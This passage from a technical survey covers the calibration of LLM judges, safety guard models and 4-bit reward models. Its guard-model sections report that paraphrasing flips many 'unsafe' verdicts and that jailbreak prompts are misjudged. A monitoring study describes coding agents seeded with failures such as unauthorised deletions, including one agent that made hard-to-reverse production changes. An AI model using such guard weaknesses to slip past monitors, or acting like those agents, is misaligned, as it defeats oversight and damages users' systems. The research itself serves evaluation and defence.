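| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.68 | 0.70 | – |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.65 | 0.65 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.56 | – |

VERDI beat token probabilities for every judge where both were available. The 0.56 result for Qwen3.5-27B on FEVER varied by 0.19 between test splits, so it may be no better than guessing.

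These values are high enough to be useful on some tasks. In one Indeed production check of whether job details were accurate, GPT-5.4-mini was right in 83.7% of cases. At the best threshold, flagging 23% of its verdicts for review caught 88% of the errors, and the unflagged verdicts were 97.1% accurate.

Contradictions do not seem to explain most of this success. On Indeed's own data, the four surface features alone reached an AUROC of 0.84, slightly above the 0.83 for all seven, while the three signals alone reached 0.72. The method also tends to miss errors where the judge misreads the evidence and then reasons consistently from its mistake. On FEVER, 59% of the errors were of this kind, with an alignment of at least 0.8.

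A regression fitted on one task often failed on another. Weights learned from Indeed's data had an AUROC of 0.52 on SummEval, close to chance. Weights learned from FEVER did better, with AUROCs of 0.76 on Indeed's data and 0.62 on SummEval. Weights transferred reasonably well between judges. Regressions fitted on GPT-4.1-mini's analyses had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.69 when applied to the Qwen models' analyses.

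### Correcting the scores of a weak judge

Temperature scaling needs neither hidden states nor written reasoning. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (Nandakishore, 2026) applied it to CLM-v0.1-8B, an open model that chooses between answers by comparing numerical representations of their meaning instead of writing a verdict. The study fitted one temperature on 30% of the items pooled from six benchmarks and tested it on the other 70%. RewardBench 2 appears both in its original form, with four answers to choose from, and split into pairs. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains invented information.

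| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 54.9% | 23.5% | 3.2% | 0.59 |
| RewardBench 2, four answers | 35.1% | 40.2% | 6.1% | 0.61 |
| RewardBench 2, pairs | 59.3% | 28.3% | 4.9% | 0.60 |
| RM-Bench | 50.8% | 34.3% | 4.2% | 0.49 |
| JudgeBench | 47.5% | 35.4% | 6.2% | 0.55 |
| HaluEval | 58.1% | 25.5% | 6.0% | 0.50 |

The fitted temperature was 20.1, the highest value the software allowed. Dividing the judge's margins by 20.1 brings its confidence close to 50%. For example, a margin of 4, which means 98% confidence, shrinks to 0.2, which means 55%. Since the judge is right on about half of the pairs, 55% is close to its actual accuracy, and the ECE falls even though no verdict has changed.

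In the extreme case, HaluEval, CLM gave the same answer to every item, so it did not distinguish invented information from accurate information. Yet its ECE was 0.9% with a temperature fitted to that benchmark alone.

Nandakishore then tried three rules for finding a confidence threshold above which at most 10% of verdicts would be wrong. The rules differed in how cautiously they estimated the error rate, and all three failed to find a threshold on five of the six benchmarks. On the sixth, RM-Bench, two of the rules gave a threshold of 0.70, but at most six items passed it on any other benchmark. After the correction, a pairwise verdict needs an original margin of about 44 to reach 90% confidence.

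The study also built a cascade that kept CLM's more confident verdicts and sent the rest to a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B. To retain 97% of the stronger judge's accuracy, the cascade had to send it 92% to 100% of items. Sending the same number of items chosen at random worked about as well, with 84.8% accuracy on RewardBench against 85.4% for the cascade.

A better judge would have helped far more than better confidence. Qwen3-8B, a generative judge of the same size, scored 61% to 78% on these benchmarks, and a Skywork reward model of that size scored 76% to 98% on the five it could answer.

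### Using a correction on another task

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections on one task and applied them to another. Their thirteen judges rated answers to eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarisation and programming. Each judge saw a reference answer and scored another model's answer from 0 to 1 for correctness. They treated this score as the judge's probability that the answer was right.

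Every task had 40 items. The study fitted each correction on 24 items from the first task and tested it on 24 items from the second. The second task's other 16 items served as a small labelled sample. Eight tasks give 56 ordered pairs per judge, so the main experiment, with eight judges, had 448 transfers. Five more judges and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176. A correction counted as harmful if the Brier score on the second task was worse with it than without it.

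The main experiment gave these results:

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Isotonic regression, from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Platt scaling, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
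| Temperature, 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The improvements were large partly because the judges' original confidence scores were so poor. The average Brier score before correction was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that a judge gets by answering 50% every time. The best correction reduced it to about 0.243. As with CLM, much of the benefit probably came from making bad confidence scores less extreme.

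That would also explain why temperature scaling carried over better than Platt scaling. A high temperature moves every score towards 50%, which is rarely disastrous. Platt scaling also learns a shift that reflects the share of answers that were right on the first task. If 80% of the mathematics answers are right and 20% of the programs work, a shift learned on mathematics makes the scores for programs far too high. In a fifth of the Platt fits, the slope was close to zero, so every answer received nearly the same probability.

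Transferring a correction was riskier for judges that started with better scores. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average Brier score of 0.299, and Platt scaling fitted on another task was harmful in 55% of their transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and Platt scaling from another task raised its score by 0.052 on average, while fitting the scaling on 16 labels from the new task lowered the score by 0.052. Sonnet was the only judge of its class in the study, and the result of any single transfer is noisy because each task had only 24 test items. The other twelve judges all ran in 4-bit NF4 form with no 16-bit versions for comparison, so the study does not show whether quantisation affected the transfers.

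The accuracy gap, as Afrin and Shihab call it, is the difference between the two tasks in the share of rated answers that are right. It was a weak predictor of bad transfer. Its correlation with the effect of Platt scaling was 0.25, with a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.55, and fell to 0.09 on the second set of answers.

The gap can be misleading because it can be zero whether or not the judge is calibrated. For example, a judge gives half of the answers a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the first task, 25% of the low-scoring answers and 75% of the high-scoring ones are right, so the judge is calibrated. On a second task, 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring ones are right. Half of the answers are right on each task, so the gap is zero, but the calibration error on the second task is 0.5. On a third task that resembles the first, both the gap and the calibration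 error are zero.

The gap is informative when the judge's average score doesn't change by the same amount. If the share of right answers falls by 30 points between tasks and the average corrected score falls by only 10, the calibration error on the new task must be at least 20 points, provided the two averages matched on the first task. The study includes a statistical test for rejecting a correction based on this comparison. With 16 labels per task, the test rejected no corrections, and with 1,024 it detected only 13% of the corrections that were off by more than 10 points.

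Measuring the gap requires labels from the new task anyway, and the table shows that 16 of them are better used to fit a new temperature. Without further assumptions, every method needs some labels, because the same scores on the same texts are compatible with either 25% or 75% of the answers being right. Any single probability is at least 25 points off in one of those cases.

A new correction also requires a new threshold. In one test, an operator accepted answers with a score of at least 0.5. Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks lowered many scores below that threshold, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

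How well corrections to graded scores work also depends on the task. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) mapped judges' grades from 1 to 5 onto the grades people gave. Most methods brought the two closer, but the median rank correlation between them stayed at 0.494. Every method did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where the grading criteria change from item to item, so no single mapping suits the whole set.

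### Recalibrating a panel of judges

Several judges together can supply information that one judge's scores lack. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, argues that keeping only the most accurate judges, as is usually advised, is a mistake if the aim is good probabilities and some labelled comparisons are available.

The method first counts how often each judge was right on the labelled comparisons. A judge with $r$ right and $w$ wrong verdicts gets the weight

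$$\log\frac{r+1}{w+1},$$

which the method adds if the judge votes for A and subtracts if it votes for B. The sigmoid of the total is the probability that A is better. A judge with 70 right and 30 wrong verdicts has a weight of 0.83, and one with 30 right and 70 wrong has −0.83, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B.

The sum treats the judges as independent, which makes large panels overconfident. Ten judges with a weight of 0.83 that always make the same mistakes would together produce a confidence of 99.98%, although they know no more than one judge with a confidence of 70%. The method therefore recalibrates the panel's probability $p$ with

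$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\log p + b\log(1-p) + c\bigr),$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ come from the labelled comparisons. Unlike temperature scaling, this can treat high and low probabilities differently.

Before recalibration, the full panel of 174 reward models did worse on RewardBench 2 than the five most accurate models, with an NLL of 1.45 compared with 0.68. After recalibration, Li reports 0.006 for the full panel and 0.013 for the top five. The full panel also had the lower NLL on JudgeBench (0.016 against 0.019), RewardBench and LLMBar.

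Weaker judges can help because their agreement or disagreement indicates how hard a comparison is. Suppose one judge is right 80% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with independent errors. The strong judge always determines the verdict, so the weak ones don't improve accuracy. But when both agree with it, the verdict is right 90% of the time, and when both disagree, it is right only 64% of the time. Including the weak judges lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.152, though choosing judges by accuracy alone would have removed them.

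With unlimited labelled data, more judges can never make the best achievable NLL or Brier score worse, because the method can ignore a useless one. Even a judge that is usually wrong can help. If judges err independently and judge $k$ is right with probability $p_k$, the best weighted vote is wrong with a probability of at most

$$\tfrac12\prod_k \sqrt{1-(2p_k-1)^2}.$$

A judge with 30% accuracy reduces this bound as much as one with 70% accuracy, and only a judge with exactly 50% accuracy does not reduce it.

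The reported scores are hard to accept. A wrong verdict adds at least 0.69 to the NLL sum, so an average NLL of 0.016 on JudgeBench allows at most 2.3% of verdicts to be wrong. Before recalibration, the same panel was wrong on 26% of pairs, and adjusting a single probability is unlikely to correct that many errors. One possible cause is how the labels were coded. If the better answer were nearly always labelled A, the fitted constant $c$ could favour A regardless of the judges' verdicts. These figures affect how large the advantage of weaker judges appears, but the argument for weaker judges doesn't depend on them.

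The full panel did not always do best. On LLMBar, the ten most accurate judges did slightly better than all 53, which included two that were right 41% and 45% of the time. Adding similar judges also helps less than one might expect from their number. On JudgeBench, keeping one judge from each of nine model families gave an NLL of 0.0185, compared with 0.0157 for all 38 judges. An operator has to weigh the gain from a larger panel against the cost of running every judge on every comparison.

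## Safety classifiers: confident errors and saturated scores

A guard model usually acts on a text without anyone checking its verdict, so a confident error can block a harmless question or let a harmful answer through. In October 2024, *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presented an early broad test of guard models' confidence, covering nine open models on 12 public datasets. Six of the models could classify both prompts and responses, and three could classify only responses. The paper calculated confidence from the logits of the two verdict tokens.

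### Nine guard models in 2024

The table gives the results for four of the nine models.

| Guard model | Average ECE, prompts | Lowest and highest on one prompt dataset | Average ECE, responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 9.0% and 68.1% | 22.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 7.6% and 33.4% | 24.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 4.4% and 33.8% | 18.8% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4% |

WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for prompts and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses. Both averages are still high for an operator who wants to act on the classifier's confidence. On one set of prompts that Liu and colleagues examined closely, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence of 90% to 100%. The variation in ECE between datasets is a bigger practical problem than the averages. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset but 68.1% on the harmful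 requests in HarmBench, which suggests that it confidently called most of those requests safe.

The study also tested WildGuard on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and reported an F1 of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures are right, WildGuard's main calibration problem on jailbreaks was underconfidence, contrary to the paper's general finding of overconfidence. At that F1, at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, and wrong verdicts cannot add more than their own share to the ECE. At least 21.5 points of the ECE must therefore come from correct verdicts with low confidence.

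Calibration also depended on which model had written the response. WildGuard's ECE on responses to jailbreaks was 9.2% when Qwen had written them and 37.3% when Koala, an older chat model, had. Liu and colleagues suspect that guard models trained on one model's responses don't generalise well to other models' responses.

### Corrections without labels from the task

Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard model on XSTest, a small set of safe and unsafe prompts, and used it on every other dataset. They compared this with contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It runs the guard model on a blank input and treats any preference for one verdict as bias. If $m$ is the margin for a text (positive for "unsafe") and $m_0$ the margin for the blank input, the correction amounts to

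$$m' = m - m_0.$$

Suppose a guard model assigns a blank prompt a 10% probability of being unsafe, which is a margin of −2.20. It assigns a text a 20% probability, which is a margin of −1.39. Subtracting the blank prompt's margin from the text's gives a corrected margin of +0.81. This raises the text's probability of being unsafe to 69% and changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

Contextual calibration gave the lowest average ECE on prompts for four of the six models, but it raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction moved every margin 5.3 points towards "unsafe". This reduced the ECE from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench's harmful requests, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's dataset, which also contains harmless text. A blank prompt is in fact safe, so it is doubtful that all of the 5.3-point margin is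 bias.

On responses, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE for eight of the nine models, though only by 0.5 to 3.3 points. No correction brought any model's average ECE below 14%.

### The overconfident error rate

ECE averages over all verdicts, while an operator who reviews only doubtful cases mainly needs to know how many errors will escape review. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured this with the overconfident error rate, the share of all examples that a guard model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence:

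$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[y_i=0 \text{ and } c_i>0.9].$$

If a guard model gets 120 of 1,000 texts wrong and is more than 90% confident in 70 of those verdicts, its rate of confident errors is 7%. Additional low-confidence errors would lower the model's average confidence on errors, but they would not lower this rate.

Lek and colleagues used it to evaluate their own model, LLaDA-Guard. The model hides some of the words in a text and computes the log-probability of filling them in correctly, first given the label "unsafe" and then given the label "safe". The difference between the two log-probabilities is its margin. An ordinary guard model instead predicts the verdict directly from the text. LLaDA-Guard's standard setting hides 15% of the words and uses three random selections for each label, so a verdict takes six passes.

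The table compares it with other guard models. AUPRC summarises how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones across all thresholds, while F1 uses a fixed threshold of 50%. Both are averages over six datasets. The ECE and NLL averages also include a seventh, PHTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing a mosquito.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | NLL |
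|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 8.75% | 0.33 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.48 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 83.2% | 12.6% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 12.7% | 1.69 |

LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average ECE (0.0875) and a low overconfident error rate. Qwen3Guard ranked texts best but was substantially worse on both measures. Llama Guard 4 had almost the same ECE as NemoGuard but more than three times its NLL, probably because some of its errors had confidence extremely close to 100%.

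### How a good ranking can hide confident errors

A guard model can rank texts perfectly and still make confident errors, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores, while an error depends on which side of the threshold a score falls. Suppose a model classifies 100 texts. It gives 50 unsafe texts a 99.8% probability of being unsafe and 40 harmless texts a probability of 0.2%. It gives the other 10, which are harmless but mention poison, a probability of 95%. Every unsafe text scores higher than every harmless one, so the ranking is perfect. But at a threshold of 50%, the model calls the 10 texts that mention poison unsafe with 95% confidence, so its overconfident error rate is 10%.

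A threshold of 97% would remove all ten errors, but the operator needs labelled texts to discover that. Temperature scaling would lower the confidence in these verdicts without correcting them.

On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B had a higher AUPRC than LLaDA-Guard (89.8% versus 84.5%) but a lower F1 at the 50% threshold (68.9% versus 77.6%).

Some of these errors may reflect a difference in policy. Lek and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial text as unsafe. If a dataset's annotators were more permissive and labelled such text safe, a confident "unsafe" verdict counts as a false alarm. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better calibration for the smallest Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it reports an ECE of 4.5% and an F1 of 78.8%, whereas Lek and colleagues report 28.8%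 and 66.1%. The two studies probably used different modes or converted the labels differently. A guard model's ECE is hard to interpret without knowing these choices.

The evidence for LLaDA-Guard's own calibration is also weaker than its average ECE suggests. It had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 was less than one point. Filling in the text improved AUPRC and F1 compared with having the same model predict the verdict directly, but this comparison did not cover calibration. The lower ECE could therefore partly come from the underlying language model or its training data.

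### Rewording and unfamiliar formats

A confident verdict can also depend on superficial wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a language model to paraphrase responses and checked whether six guard models changed their verdicts. At least one paraphrase flipped the verdict for 36% to 75% of the responses that a guard model had rated at least 75% likely to be unsafe, but for less than 1% of those it had rated at least 75% likely to be safe.

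Not all of these flips were errors, because the paraphrase filter accepted some sentence pairs that differed in meaning. Llama Guard 3, for example, gave "Don't let anyone in" a 21% probability of being safe and "Prevent any unauthorized access" 90%, but the second sentence is arguably milder. In a test against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs the filter accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected most of the genuine paraphrases.

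Pinneri and Louizos then fine-tuned the guard models to give paraphrases similar scores. On BeaverTails, a dataset of labelled responses, this improved calibration for some models and worsened it for others.

| Guard model | Original ECE | With temperature scaling | With paraphrase training | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25.6% | 17.4% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 48.4% | 32.2% | 42.8% | 22.0% |
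| Granite Guardian 8B | 8.7% | 8.7% | 13.0% | 4.5% |

The original ShieldGemma was right on only 48% of the texts. If its ECE came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence must have been about 96%. Its fitted temperature reached the limit of 5, and a higher temperature might have reduced the calibration error further.

A change of format can hurt a guard model's calibration more than a change of wording. Pham and colleagues tested guard models on logs of AI agents using tools (ATBench) and on two benchmarks that supply the rules with the text (PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench). Every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three.

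Their own model, UniGuard, starts from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and learns from 1,000 safety cases, each written in several formats, such as a prompt, a conversation and an agent's log. An extra training loss compares its confidence $c$ in one version of a case with $r$, the average probability it gives the correct label in the other versions:

$$\lambda_{\text{over}}\max(0,\,c-r-\delta_+)^2+\lambda_{\text{under}}\max(0,\,r-c-\delta_-)^2.$$

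The margins $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$ allow small differences between the model's confidence and $r$. Pham and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{over}}$ higher than $\lambda_{\text{under}}$ because a person can review a doubtful verdict, while a confident error takes effect without review. If the model assigns the correct label probabilities of 90%, 80% and 40% in the other versions, $r$ is their average, 70%, and a confidence of 95% is penalized.

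| ECE | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 49.2% | 41.4% | 39.5% |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 45.0% | 15.2% | 8.2% |
| UniGuard without the confidence loss | 26.4% | 38.1% | 25.4% |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | 22.4% | 20.7% | 12.3% |
| UniGuard | 7.9% | 10.0% | 5.9% |

PolicyGuard was reasonably calibrated on the two benchmarks with supplied rules, the task it was built for, but badly calibrated on agent logs. The confidence loss hardly changed UniGuard's F1, so it helped almost entirely by improving the confidence estimates. On ordinary prompts and responses, UniGuard's average ECE was almost the same as its base model's. The model's developers reported these results, and all three benchmarks are closer to its training formats than a new system's data might be.

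### Scores stuck at zero or one

Many operators set a guard model's score threshold so that it blocks at most 1% of harmless text, which works only if the scores differ enough. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two guard models that can also check images. Na's own ResponseGuard gives a probability in a single pass without generating text, while GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

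Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of scores were at zero or one. With such scores, confidence is almost always 100%, so the ECE is close to the error rate. When Na limited false positives to 1%, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful responses it catches).

For example, two guard models could score the same 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless responses and give the same verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, even though one outputs only scores of 0 and 1. Each cell in the table shows how many harmful and how many harmless responses are blocked.

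| Threshold | Guard model with varied scores | Guard model with scores of 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 850 harmful, 1,000 harmless | 850 harmful, 1,000 harmless |
| 0.90 | 700 harmful, 300 harmless | 850 harmful, 1,000 harmless |
| 0.97 | 550 harmful, 100 harmless | 850 harmful, 1,000 harmless |
| Above 1 | none | none |

A 1% limit lets the operator block 100 harmless responses. The first guard model meets this limit at a threshold of 0.97 and still catches 55% of the harmful responses. The second blocks either 1,000 harmless responses or none, whatever the threshold. The operator could block a random tenth of the responses that the second model scores 1, but this would stop only 85 harmful responses along with 100 harmless ones, a tenth of the original recall. The same calculation would give Na's result if the reasoning guard normally flagged about 10% of harmless responses.

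Temperature scaling cannot separate scores that are exactly equal. Some ties come only from rounding. Logit margins of 12 and 20, for example, both round to a probability of 1.0000, but an operator with access to the logits can tell them apart. This helps only if errors are less frequent at larger margins.

Repeated sampling would probably not help the reasoning guard much either. When Na reran it on the same input, two runs disagreed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases, so repeated samples would still agree completely on most verdicts.

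ResponseGuard's scores were useful for deciding which cases to escalate. Its error rate was 17.2% overall and 5.5% on the half of the cases where it was most confident. But a guard model that is well calibrated on single verdicts can still raise many false alarms when it checks the same answer repeatedly. Na also ran ResponseGuard after every sentence of an answer and stopped the answer once the probability of harm reached 50%. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones.

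Na tested his own model against a single reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Severity scores for coding agents

Some safety judges grade how serious a problem is instead of choosing between safe and unsafe. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) covers 16 language models that scored the work of coding agents from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). The test had 2,904 sessions with deliberately inserted failures, such as exposed passwords or unauthorised deletions.

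These scores are not probabilities, so ECE does not apply. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used two other measures. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely a judge's ranking of sessions matches the reference ranking, with 1 meaning the rankings are identical, so it suits an operator who wants to find the worst 50 sessions. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between a judge's score and the reference score, and is useful when an operator reviews every session above a fixed score.

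Suppose four sessions have true severities of 3, 6, 8 and 9. One judge scores them 1, 4, 6 and 7. Its rank correlation is perfect, but its MAE is 2, and a rule to review every session scored 8 or higher would miss the two most severe sessions. Another judge scores them 3, 6, 9 and 8. Its rank correlation is 0.8, but its MAE is 0.5, and the same rule would catch both.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rank correlation, 0.90, and GPT-5.5 had the lowest MAE, also 0.90. An average error of almost a full point can change whether a session near a review threshold gets reviewed. Claude models tended to score sessions too low and Gemini 2.5 Flash too high, so the same threshold would send different numbers of sessions to review depending on the judge.

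Individual scores could be much further off. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to data. The reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 2, while GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another, an agent saved a website token that was public by design. The reference score was 2, but GPT-5.5 again gave it 7.

Averaging repeated scores from one judge removed some random variation but left its bias, so MAE barely improved for most models. Averaging different judges worked better because their biases partly cancelled. The average of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had an MAE of 0.85 and a rank correlation of 0.91. Apollo Research chose this pair using the same sessions it used to measure the result, so the gain may be smaller on new sessions. Judges from the same company often made similar errors; the correlation between two Claude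 models' errors was as high as 0.78.

The reference scores came from several language models that were told which failure had been inserted. Apollo Research's staff agreed with these scores in 99 of the 100 sessions they checked by hand, but any bias that the reference models share with the judges would make the judges look better than they are. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, so the measurements are least certain for the most severe failures.

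## Reward models quantised to 4 bits: which preferences change and what follows

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B, a small reward model, ranks 88.41% of the pairs on RewardBench correctly with 16-bit weights and 88.38% with the 4-bit format NF4. Accuracy barely changed, but Shewale and colleagues compared the two versions pair by pair and found that 119 of the 2,985 decisions had flipped. Quantisation turned 60 right decisions into wrong ones and 59 wrong decisions into right ones, so the number of right decisions fell by only one.

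Shewale and colleagues made the same comparison for eight reward models. Six are Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and two are GRM models, which their developers trained with a different method. They quantised the Skywork models with NF4, FP4, INT4-RTN and GPTQ, and the GRM models with all of these except GPTQ, which makes 30 settings. They also tested three language-model judges. Besides RewardBench, they used 1,260 mathematics problems, each with one correct solution and three wrong ones that another language model had written to be persuasive.

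The study is a preprint. According to its disclosure, the language model Claude drafted the text and wrote the analysis code under the authors' direction, and the authors ran the experiments and checked every number. The flip counts, churn and accuracy changes in the main table are consistent with one another, but one of the study's conclusions about quantisers does not follow from them.

### Churn and accuracy

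A flip is harmful if it makes a right decision wrong and helpful if it makes a wrong one right. In a comparison between two answers, every flip is one or the other. With $h$ harmful and $g$ helpful flips among $n$ decisions,

$$\text{churn} = \frac{h+g}{n}, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = \frac{g-h}{n}.$$

The table shows the churn on RewardBench, with the change in accuracy in percentage points in brackets.

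| Reward model | NF4 | FP4 | INT4-RTN | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3-0.6B | 6.8% (−2.1) | 12.3% (−5.5) | 12.3% (−5.0) | 7.7% (−2.8) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-1B | 4.0% (0.0) | 7.0% (−2.1) | 7.0% (−1.5) | 9.2% (−4.2) |
| Skywork, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.6% (−1.0) | 5.4% (−2.6) | 6.2% (−3.3) | 4.5% (−1.5) |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4% (−0.9) | 3.6% (−1.5) | 3.0% (−0.3) | 2.8% (−1.3) |
| Skywork, Qwen3-4B | 1.2% (−0.4) | 1.9% (−0.6) | 2.3% (−0.6) | 1.8% (−0.6) |
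| Skywork, Qwen3-8B | 1.2% (−0.2) | 1.4% (−0.1) | 1.6% (−0.7) | 1.1% (−0.1) |
| GRM, Gemma2-2B | 2.9% (−0.6) | 4.6% (−1.5) | 5.0% (−0.8) | – |
| GRM, Llama-3.2-3B | 2.7% (−0.3) | 3.6% (−0.4) | 3.9% (−0.6) | – |

Accuracy fell in all 30 settings. For the 1B model under NF4 it fell by only one pair, because harmful and helpful flips almost balanced, but that setting is an extreme case. Under INT4-RTN, the 0.6B model had 258 harmful flips and 110 helpful ones. In 15 of the 24 Skywork settings, harmful flips outnumbered helpful ones by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for the number of tests.

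The change in accuracy is a poor guide to how many decisions changed. The 3B Llama model under FP4 changed 106 decisions, slightly fewer than the 1B model under NF4, but it lost 1.5 points of accuracy because 76 of those changes were from correct to incorrect.

Shewale and colleagues' table suggests that the choice of model matters more than the choice of quantiser, although they write the opposite. Going from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters multiplied churn by 5.6 under NF4 and by 7.7 under INT4-RTN. For any given model, the worst quantiser flipped at most 2.3 times as many decisions as the best one.

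GPTQ did not reliably beat simple rounding (INT4-RTN). On the 1B model it flipped more decisions than INT4-RTN, even though its error in the layer outputs was about a third as large in the layers the researchers checked. Training the quantiser's scales to preserve the original margins reduced the margin noise by 11% to 19% with INT4-RTN but had no clear effect when training started from GPTQ.

Churn was highest on difficult pairs. It reached 12% to 13% on the adversarial pairs from LLMBar and stayed in the low single digits on easy chat questions.

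Earlier work on ordinary language models had found the same cancellation. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, introduced the term "flips" for answers that change between right and wrong under compression. Accuracy stayed within one point for most of the models they quantised, but up to 13.6% of the answers flipped. More recently, in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter "decision model" that chooses from a fixed list of options, on 31,275 questions. A 4-bit version gave only six fewer correct answers than the original, but 436 answers had become wrong and 430 right.

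### Changes that occur without quantisation

Some churn may come from how the software does its arithmetic. BF16 keeps only two or three significant digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three digits, for example, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. The order depends partly on how many texts the inference software processes together, so the same model can give the same answer slightly different scores.

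A user told RewardBench's developers that results varied with the batch size, the number of texts processed at once. In *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, from the newsletter Interconnects, the developers tested a strong reward model on 985 pairs from UltraFeedback. Its accuracy was 76.4% with a batch size of 1 and 77.6% with a batch size of 20. Quantisation changed accuracy by less than this 1.2-point difference in 17 of the 30 settings of Shewale and colleagues. The developers conclude that an error of 1% to 3% is unavoidable in most such results.

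The developers found other causes besides rounding: cut-off texts, incorrect prompt formats and one implementation that gave different scores to identical copies of a text in the same batch. For an older model, changing how the software cut and padded texts reduced the spread between batch sizes from 4.6 points to 1.4.

Effects were smaller in controlled experiments. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 text classifiers and changed one setting at a time. Changing only the batch shape never changed a label with 32-bit numbers, but with BF16 it moved predicted probabilities by up to 56.7 percentage points, and labels changed mainly where the margin was small. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that rearranging a batch changed at most 0.6% of choices with 16-bit weights and 0.4% with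 NF4. With the 8-bit method LLM.int8(), rearranging changed up to 6.4% of choices, and for two models it changed more choices than switching from 16 to 8 bits did.

Blagojevich and Sunderland measured ordinary software effects and the effects of quantisation on the same 2,400 decisions. Their second model, Clef-flash, has 9 billion parameters. The ranges cover different number formats and software packages.

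| What changed | Churn, Clef-flash 9B | Churn, Clef 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting the server with the same settings | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Inference software, both versions in BF16 | 0.25–0.33% | 0.54–0.67% |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 0.33% | 0.62% |
| Code that computes one type of layer | 0.42% | 0.58% |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

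Quantisation to 4 bits changed far more decisions than anything else, but the software effects were not negligible. Restarting the server for one 4-bit format, NVFP4, changed 20 to 22 decisions in the main test, about a seventh as many as the quantisation itself. A comparison based on one run of each version includes this noise.

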